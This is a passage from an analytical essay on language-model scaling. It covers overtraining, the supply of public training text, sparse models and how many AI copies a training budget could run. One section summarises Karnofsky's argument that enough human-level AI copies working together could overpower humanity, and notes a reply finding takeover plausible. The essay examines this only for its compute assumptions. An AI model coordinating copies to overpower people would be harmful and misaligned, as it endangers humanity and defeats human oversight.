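Twentyfold overtraining raises the compute by a factor of 2.2. The bound still holds, because it concerns the compute that would be enough if a developer used it well, and overtraining does not change that amount. But the forecast date moves later, because Epoch compared the requirement with the compute of actual training runs. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the rate Alexander gave in his review of Cotra's forecast, twentyfold overtraining delays the date by four months and hundredfold overtraining delays it by nine.

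The faulty Chinchilla constants have a much larger effect. Besiroglu, who helped design the Direct Approach, later led the team that corrected them. The correction lowers the compute requirement by a factor of about 180, which brings the date forward by more than two years at the same growth rate. The uncertainty about human judges is far larger than either effect. Epoch's range for the slowdown factor, from about 10 to 290, corresponds to a range of roughly eight orders of magnitude in compute.

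The bound is weaker at step 1. E is the loss that one kind of network approaches on one collection of text, and it need not equal the true unpredictability of human writing. If E is too high by even 0.005, part of the gap between the model and human text never closes, and no amount of compute reaches the target. Besiroglu's correction moved the estimate of E by 0.124, or 28 times the target. Epoch called the bound "soft", and *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) fairly describes the result as a forecast conditional on the scaling laws continuing.

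The calculation also assumes that enough text exists. Even at the optimal ratio, the corrected version needs 23 quadrillion tokens, about 75 times Epoch's later estimate of all usable public text. By the same formula, a model trained on all of that text would have a data penalty of 0.0105. A larger model could not make up for this, because the penalty is more than twice the total allowance of 0.0044. Reaching the bound would require algorithms that learn more from each token, or text from other sources.

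### Two estimates of the stock of text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training sets with the amount of text available. It projected the size of training sets in two ways, by extending the historical trend and by applying Chinchilla's rule to expected compute. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) revised the estimate.

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
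|---|---|---|
| Text counted | High-quality: books, papers, news, Wikipedia, filtered web pages | All public human text, adjusted for quality and repeated use |
| Stock | 9 trillion words, about 12 trillion tokens | 300 trillion tokens |
| 90% interval | 6 to 23 trillion tokens | 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens |
| Stock used up | 2024, almost surely before 2027 | 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032 |

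The 2022 paper separately estimated a much larger stock of low-quality text, such as social media posts, and projected that this stock would run out between 2030 and 2050.

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* gives two reasons for the revision. Researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages can be better training text than books and papers, which raised the estimated high-quality stock about fivefold. They had also found that a model can train on the same text several times with little loss of quality, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. Multiplying the old estimate, which Epoch gives as roughly 10 trillion tokens, by both factors accounts for 100 to 250 of the 300 trillion.

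The 2022 forecast was right about when training sets would reach the estimated stock of high-quality text. Databricks trained its DBRX model on 12 trillion tokens of text and code in March 2024, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion a month later. Both training sets were at or above the central estimate of that stock. But training sets kept growing, and the researchers' mistake was in what they had counted as good text.

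### Why overtraining uses up text sooner

If r is the number of training tokens per parameter, a model trained on D tokens has D/r parameters. Putting this into C = 6ND gives C = 6D²/r, and therefore

D = sqrt(C × r / 6).

At a fixed compute budget, a 20-fold higher ratio of training tokens to parameters multiplies the data by the square root of 20, or about 4.5, and divides the model's size by the same number. Demand for data grows more slowly than the ratio because the smaller model uses less compute per token.

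Compute growth enters the formula in the same way as overtraining. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Overtraining by a factor of five therefore has the same effect on the demand for text as one more year of growth. Overtraining by a factor of m brings forward the date when training data runs out by ln(m)/ln(5) years, which is 1.9 years for a factor of 20 and 2.9 years for a factor of 100.

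Epoch projected that more overtraining would use up the stock of training data sooner. The stock would last until 2028 with compute-optimal training, 2027 with fivefold overtraining, and 2025 with hundredfold overtraining. The formula gives about 2026 for twentyfold overtraining, the level Epoch later reported for recent open-weight models.

Epoch derived these levels of overtraining from a model of a developer's profits. The developer splits a fixed compute budget between training and serving, and chooses N, D and the price per token, P. Demand is proportional to

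(reducible loss)^−r′ × P^−h,

where r′ measures how strongly customers respond to quality and h how strongly they respond to price. With r′ = 7 and h = 1.1, the most profitable model is close to Chinchilla's rule. Raising h to 2 gives about fivefold overtraining. With r′ = 10 and h = 2.4, the best degree of overtraining rises with the budget and reaches about 100 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. A small model is worth more when low prices attract many more customers. Epoch had no measurements of r′ or h, so the three levels are scenarios.

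### Why sparse models also need more text

A sparse model uses compute only for its active parameters, so the ratio in the formula is tokens per active parameter. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion active parameters. If all 671 billion parameters had been active, the same compute would have been enough for only 0.8 trillion tokens. A dense model trained by Chinchilla's 20-to-1 rule with that compute would have 166 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens, so DeepSeek needed 4.5 times as much text as the rule implies.

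A sparse model may need some of that extra text to make the best use of its compute. In DeepSeek-V3, each routed expert learns on average from about 460 billion of the 14.8 trillion tokens. The fit by Wan and colleagues, described earlier, gives a best training set 1.6 times as large as Chinchilla's at their largest compute budget, but the two training sets are nearly equal in size when the fit is extended to DeepSeek-V3's budget. The LessWrong estimate for a very sparse model implies 2.4 times as much text as a dense model needs. On these estimates, sparsity alone would make training data run out between zero and about one year sooner. Epoch's projections, which use the ratio for dense models, do not include this effect.

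DeepSeek's next generation shows both effects. The larger model, V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on more than 32 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026). It was trained on about 650 tokens per active parameter, up from 400 for V3. Training compute rose about 2.9-fold and the ratio of tokens to active parameters rose 1.6-fold, so the training set grew by the square root of their product, or 2.2-fold. V4 Pro's training set had about 20 tokens per total parameter.

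### Projected and disclosed training sets

The next table applies the formula to the largest training runs. It starts from the 5 × 10^26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 in 2025 and assumes that compute grows fivefold each year. Token counts are in trillions.

| Year | Largest run (FLOP) | 20 tokens per parameter | 100 | 400 | 2,000 | Large disclosed training set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
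| 2024 | 1 × 10^26 | 18 | 41 | 82 | 183 | 18 (Qwen2.5) |
| 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 41 | 91 | 183 | 408 | 40 (Llama 4 Scout) |
| 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 91 | 204 | 408 | 913 | more than 32 (DeepSeek-V4) |

If developers had overtrained their largest models a hundredfold, they would have passed 300 trillion tokens by 2025. No developer has disclosed a training set close to that size. Scout, released in April 2025, was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which is 13% of Epoch's central estimate and less than half of its lower limit. The largest training sets for open-weight models seem to have grown little since then.

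The close match with the 20-to-1 column in 2024 and 2025 is a coincidence. Llama 4 Scout, which has 17 billion active parameters, was trained on about 2,400 tokens per active parameter, roughly a hundred times the 20-to-1 ratio. Epoch's scenario applied hundredfold overtraining to the largest runs, but Scout is a small model whose training took only about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's.

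Developers seem to collect one large body of text and train models of several sizes on it, as Meta did with Llama 3. Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens for Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 235 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro and the much smaller V4 Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, on more than 32 trillion tokens each. The small models have very high ratios of tokens to parameters, but they don't add to the demand for text because they reuse what was collected for the large ones. An average ratio across open-weight models therefore overstates how much text the next large model needs.

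Closed models could still have used far more data, and xAI has not published the size of Grok 4's training set. However, the formula covers only the main training on text. If much of a run's compute goes to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through its own attempts at tasks, the model needs less text than the formula gives for the run's total compute.

### Repeated text

The 300 trillion tokens include repeated use of the same text, which multiplies the stock by two to five. Without repetition, the stock is about 60 to 150 trillion tokens, and Scout's training set is a quarter to two thirds of that size.

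The evidence that models can usefully train on repeated text comes mainly from a 2023 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, who trained models with up to 9 billion parameters on limited amounts of text. Up to four passes over the same text worked almost as well as using fresh text for every pass. Further passes helped less and less, and eventually not at all. Repetition can therefore multiply the stock of text by only a small number. If compute grows fivefold a year, demand for text grows 2.2-fold a year, so even multiplying the stock by five delays a shortage by only two years.

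Developers have seldom repeated training data much. Most of the open-weight models in Epoch AI's table were trained on a single pass over their data. Meta's LLaMA 65B had about 1.1 passes, and CodeT5+, a model for computer code, had almost 11. Nobody knows whether four passes work equally well for a model a hundred times larger than Muennighoff's, or for one that is also heavily overtrained.

### Synthetic text and other sources

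In 2024 Epoch was cautious about synthetic data, which had reliably improved models only in fairly narrow fields such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer before it goes into the training set. Two years later developers were using it much more broadly. Arcee had more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large, including 6.5 trillion of web text, about 1 trillion in languages other than English, and 0.8 trillion of code.

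The company Pleias trained a model of 321 million parameters entirely on synthetic text. It used 200 billion tokens derived from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, an average of 4 million tokens per article. The model is tiny, so this is weak evidence about large ones. Rewriting an article also adds few new facts, although it may help a model learn the existing ones. Published token counts show that developers believe synthetic text is worth paying for, but not how many human-written tokens it replaces.

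Other sources of data would help less than their size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that private messages and closed social media platforms would bring the total to about 3 quadrillion tokens. That would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and using the text would seriously violate people's privacy. Public video adds the equivalent of roughly another quadrillion tokens. Moonshot AI used some visual data to make Kimi K2.5. It trained Kimi K2, which had already been trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, on about 15 trillion more tokens of mixed images and text.

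Developers can also train models to learn more from each token. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes an optimiser chosen partly for this purpose. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* puts the overall efficiency gain from K2 to K3, released a year later, at about 2.5 times. That matches the rate of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year that Villalobos and colleagues cite for language models in general. These gains are savings in compute, and only part of them comes from using less data. If developers use the gains to train better models, they do not postpone the date when the text runs out, but they do make the shortage matter less.

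### A shortage would favour larger models

If developers run out of text, they have less incentive to train small, overtrained models. With the amount of text fixed, they can use extra training compute only to add parameters or make more passes over the text. Epoch AI calls adding parameters in this way undertraining. It estimates that, with 300 trillion tokens, undertraining can add the equivalent of up to two orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before progress levels off. This would take two to three orders of magnitude more compute, enough for three to six years of slowing progress.

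Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, the compute-optimal dense model for 300 trillion tokens has about 22 trillion parameters and takes 3.9 × 10^28 FLOP to train. Training a model with 100 trillion parameters, the size NVIDIA's chief executive predicted for 2023, on the same data would take 1.8 × 10^29 FLOP. That is 4.6 times the compute for the gain that 3.8 times would bring if data weren't limited, so undertraining is quite efficient at first. If the compute used in the largest runs keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a developer could train such a model in about 2029.

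Serving it would take 200 trillion FLOP per token, which would be expensive. A developer would probably prefer a sparse model with many more total parameters than active ones, or would use the compute for reasoning and reinforcement learning instead.

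## How does model size change the number of AI copies that could be run?

The compute a model needs per token also determines how many copies of it a company can run. Training takes far more compute than running a single copy, so a company that uses its training chips to run the model after training ends can run a very large number of copies. A company that rented its chips has to pay for them again, but it will probably find the money if the model can do the work of skilled employees.

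Forecasts of fast AI-driven progress depend on the number of copies because the copies could do AI research. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, expected human-level AI to increase the effort going into AI software more than tenfold, since its copies would far outnumber the tens of thousands of people doing that work. This was his main reason for thinking superintelligence would probably follow human-level AI within a year. He added that if human-level AI took less than 10^28 FLOP to train, there might be too few copies to speed up research much. Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that hundreds of millions of copies could make a decade of algorithmic progress in one year.

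### Three estimates

Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) argues that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity if there were enough of them and they worked together. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level system arrives around 2036, takes 10^30 FLOP to train and needs 10^14 FLOP per second to run. With as much compute as training took, the developer could run one copy for 10^16 seconds (about 300 million years), or several hundred million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. Both compute figures come from Cotra's report, but the figure for running the system is a tenth of her central estimate. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply by a self-described non-specialist, finds an AI takeover plausible but doubts that the argument needs so many copies.

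In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt instead worked forward from GPT-3. He estimated that people think at about 380 words, or 500 tokens, a minute. GPT-3's training compute could generate 900 billion tokens, or 3,400 years of thinking at that speed. For 2030 he expected a training run of 10^28 FLOP, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Under Chinchilla's rule, the ratio of training to running compute grows with the square root of training compute, so it rises about 180-fold. It rises another fourfold because GPT-3 was too large for its training compute. That gives 2.5 million years of work. Steinhardt lowered this to 1.8 million because he expected a shortage of text to slow the growth of training sets, though the factors he lists multiply to only 1.4 million. His range was 0.4 to 10 million.

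Davidson's best guesses were that a human-level system would take 10^36 FLOP to train and 10^16 FLOP per second to run, both with 2020 algorithms. With some further assumptions, he concluded that the world could run about 10 trillion copies by the time a developer trains the first such system. The training compute would be enough to run one copy for about 3 trillion years, or 10 trillion copies for about four months.

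| | Training compute (FLOP) | Running one copy (FLOP per second) | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt | 10^28 | 1.8 × 10^14 (implied) | 1.8 million |
| Karnofsky | 10^30 | 10^14 | 300 million |
| Davidson | 10^36 | 10^16 | 3 trillion |

A copy-year is one copy working at human speed for a year without breaks, which is more than four times the hours of a full-time job. Steinhardt and Karnofsky assumed that running a copy takes similar amounts of compute, so nearly all of the difference between their results comes from training compute.

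### The number depends on the training data

Suppose a company spends its training compute C a second time, on running the model. At 2N FLOP per token, it gets C/(2N) tokens. Since C = 6ND,

C/(2N) = 6ND/(2N) = 3D.

The parameter count cancels out, so the company can process three times as many tokens as it trained the model on, whatever the model's size. GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens, which gives the 900 billion in Steinhardt's calculation. A copy working at 10 tokens per second, slightly above the rate Steinhardt uses for humans, processes about 316 million tokens a year. The number of copy-years is therefore 3D divided by 316 million, where D is the number of training tokens.

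Model size still affects the number of copies when the training budget is fixed, because a smaller model can be trained on more tokens. The table shows the formula's results for dense models trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

| Design | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens from spending the compute again | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size NVIDIA's chief executive expected by 2023 | 100 trillion | 0.8 trillion | 2.5 trillion | 8,000 |
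| Kaplan's exponent, starting from GPT-3 | 38 trillion | 2.2 trillion | 6.6 trillion | 21,000 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 2.0 trillion | 41 trillion | 120 trillion | 0.4 million |
| 400 tokens per parameter | 0.46 trillion | 183 trillion | 550 trillion | 1.7 million |

The forecasts of enormous models therefore implied that few copies could be run. Steinhardt noticed this in a footnote. Metaculus forecasters expected at the time that the largest model of 2030 would have 2.5 quadrillion parameters, and a dense model of that size, trained with 10^28 FLOP, would allow only about 6,000 copy-years. He rejected the calculation because he thought the largest model would be an experiment like BaGuaLu rather than the most capable model.

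For sparse models, N is the number of active parameters, and the result is again 3D. Published token counts give these figures:

| Model | Training tokens | Copy-years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 0.3 trillion | 2,900 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 14.8 trillion | 140,000 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 40 trillion | 380,000 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | more than 32 trillion | more than 300,000 |

From GPT-3 to V4 Pro, training compute rose about 30-fold and active parameters fell by a factor of 3.6, so copy-years rose more than a hundredfold. If DeepSeek had spent V4 Pro's compute on a dense model with 20 training tokens per parameter, the number of copy-years would have been about 53,000.

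Scout allows nearly as many copy-years as the 2-trillion-parameter model above, although its training took less than a hundredth of the compute. These figures don't account for how capable each copy is.

The formula also implies that the two largest estimates assume very large amounts of training data. At 10 tokens per second, the compute Karnofsky assumes for running a model corresponds to 5 trillion active parameters. Training that model with 10^30 FLOP would take 33 quadrillion tokens, about 110 times Epoch's estimate of all usable public text. Davidson's figures imply 500 trillion parameters and 3 × 10^20 tokens. His number of copies is high because his training requirement lies between Cotra's medium- and long-horizon anchors, which means the model must process a vast amount of experience during training. If training on short stretches of text and short tasks turns out to be enough,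 the first human-level system will arrive sooner than he assumed, but far fewer copies of it could be run.

Karnofsky's training requirement fits Cotra's short-horizon anchor. His estimate of the number of copies is high because he assumed that each copy takes little compute to run, which implies a model that is small for its training budget. Under Chinchilla's rule, 10^30 FLOP would train a model with about 91 trillion parameters and allow about 17 million copy-years.

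Training only on the existing stock of 300 trillion tokens of text would limit the number to about 2.9 million copy-years at any budget. Other kinds of training can exceed this limit. In reinforcement learning, and when models write their own training data, the developer also uses compute to generate text, much of which it throws away. In Steinhardt's example, a model writes 32 attempts at each problem and learns from five of them. Each token used for training then takes as much compute as 8.4 forward passes instead of three, so the developer can afterwards run the model for 8.4D tokens. C/(2N) remains correct in such cases, but 3D is too low because it counts only the tokens the model learned from.

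### Reasoning, memory and long contexts

A rate of 10 tokens per second may be too low for a model that reasons in writing. Steinhardt's figure of 380 words a minute measures thought in the clipped form people think in. Written out in full sentences, the same thoughts would come to about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens per second. If a model has to write out everything a person would think, the 1.7 million copy-years in the table fall to about 190,000, and the 0.4 million to about 40,000. GovAI's *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* makes the more general point that a developer can serve fewer copies at once if performance depends on more inference per task.

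This burden may be temporary for any given task. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* points out that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls quickly. But developers tend to spend the savings on harder tasks, which need more reasoning.

The formula also assumes that chips work as efficiently when generating text as when training. At the low efficiency that Sardana's team assumed for generation, the number of copies would be about 50 times lower. That efficiency is too pessimistic for a company running hundreds of thousands of identical copies, because many copies can share each read of the parameters, even in a very sparse model.

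Developers can also choose to run fewer, faster copies. Steinhardt estimates that splitting the work over more chips can make each copy k² times faster while cutting total output by a factor of k. With k = 5, a copy that normally works at five times human speed would reach 125 times human speed, but the 1.8 million years of work would fall to 360,000.

Long contexts weaken the advantage of small models. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* notes that the compute needed per token is proportional to model size only when the context is short. Comparing each token with everything before it takes extra computation, and each copy needs memory for its own context. Neither necessarily shrinks in proportion to the parameter count, N. An agent that works on one project for days could therefore use much more than 2N FLOP per token.

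### Does a smaller model do the same work?

At 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss only 0.008 higher for the 0.46-trillion-parameter model than for the 2-trillion-parameter one. If the formula holds at that scale, the smaller model would allow 4.5 times as many copies with only a small increase in loss. It would probably recall fewer obscure facts, since recall depends on total parameter count, but a sparse model can have many total parameters and few active ones.

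Comparing models of equal quality avoids the problem. Llama 3 70B has the same predicted loss as a compute-optimal model with 175 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens. Running each model with as much compute as its training used gives 143,000 copy-years for Llama and 33,000 for the larger model, a 4.3-fold difference. Llama's smaller size accounts for a factor of 2.5, so the same hardware could run 2.5 times as many copies of it. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from the additional compute Meta used to train Llama.

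### Trading training compute for inference compute

A developer can also train a weaker model and let it work longer on each task. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) studied several ways to make this trade or its reverse. Having a model write out its reasoning raises the compute per task, while overtraining and pruning (removing parameters from a finished model) lower it. As a rule of thumb, 10 to 100 times more inference compute can replace a tenfold increase in training compute.

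MIRI checked this rule on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The weaker model needed 1.6 million tokens to match the score that a model with ten times its training compute reached with 111,300, a 14-fold difference. (MIRI gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but it is 1.2.) If both models followed Chinchilla's rule, the weaker one would be 3.2 times smaller, so it would need about 4.6 times as much inference compute for the same result, which is below the range of 10 to 100. However, this is one benchmark, and the models may differ in more than training compute.

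The trade reduces the number of copies that could be run, though human-level performance would come earlier. In the GPQA example, the developer of the weaker model needs only a tenth of the training hardware. If that is all the hardware it has, it can answer about 45 times fewer questions in the same time.

Davidson's forecast allowed for 10 trillion copies, far more than research could use, so a developer could accept fewer copies in return for a smaller training run. In one example, the developer stops training at 10^34 FLOP, a hundredth of what would otherwise be required, and has enough hardware to run 100 billion full-strength copies. Because the model is weaker, that hardware does the work of only 1 billion. Davidson thought this trade could cut the training run needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, and it brought his best-guess date forward by about five years.

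In his examples, each order of magnitude of training compute can be traded for one to two orders of magnitude of inference compute. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* gives the same range. But Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* says the trade works only over a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. The trade also requires a surplus of copies. If there are 1.7 million copy-years instead of trillions, reducing them by a factor of 100 leaves 17,000, which is no more than the human workforce Davidson had in mind.

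Crox's revision of Davidson's model also reduces the surplus, because it lowers the training requirement by a factor of 5,000. If running a copy still takes 10^16 FLOP per second, the number of copy-years falls from 3 trillion to about 600 million. If the compute needed to run a copy falls with the square root of the training compute, as under Chinchilla's rule, the number falls to about 45 billion.

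### Are the earlier estimates now too high or too low?

For a given training budget, the shift to smaller and sparser models raises the number of copies that could be run. Training on 400 tokens per active parameter instead of 20 multiplies that number by the square root of 20, or about 4.5. With Steinhardt's budget of 10^28 FLOP, this gives about 8 million copy-years at 10 tokens per second, compared with 1.7 million under Chinchilla's rule. His estimate of 1.8 million is therefore probably too low if developers find enough training data and the smaller model needs less than 4.5 times as many tokens per task.

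Karnofsky's and Davidson's estimates are too high for anything developers can train today. The largest known training run is 2,000 times smaller than Karnofsky assumed and 2 billion times smaller than Davidson assumed, and no plausible reduction in active parameters would offset the difference.

More recent estimates are closer to Steinhardt's. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of instances, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, on clusters of the size projected for about 2027. As Anthropic's chief executive, he knows his company's models and hardware, but he does not show the calculation. As a rough check, suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025 to 1.25 × 10^28 in 2027, that the training run lasts three months, and that each copy produces 100 tokens per second,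 ten times human speed. The same chips could then run 0.8 million copies of a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter, or 3.5 million copies of one trained on 400. Amodei's estimate of millions therefore fits a model with relatively few active parameters, running at the low end of his speed range. In *Dario Amodei*, a LessWrong discussion of the essay, one reader likewise argued that if powerful AI comes soon, there will be enough chips for millions or at most tens of millions of copies.

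Companies can also run copies on chips they did not use for training. Steinhardt thought a developer could increase the number of copies by another factor of ten by buying more compute. For a fixed stock of chips, the number of copies is inversely proportional to the active parameter count and does not depend on the amount of training data. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so agent capacity per unit of computing capacity grew 1.8-fold. Better serving software and models with fewer active parameters may each account for part of this gain.

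Whether a few million copies would speed up AI research as much as Davidson expected also depends on how well they can divide the work. In his analysis, the loss from doing research in parallel was the third most important influence on the speed of takeoff, after the training requirement and the gap in compute between partial and full automation. The copies would also need chips for their experiments, which would leave fewer chips to run copies.
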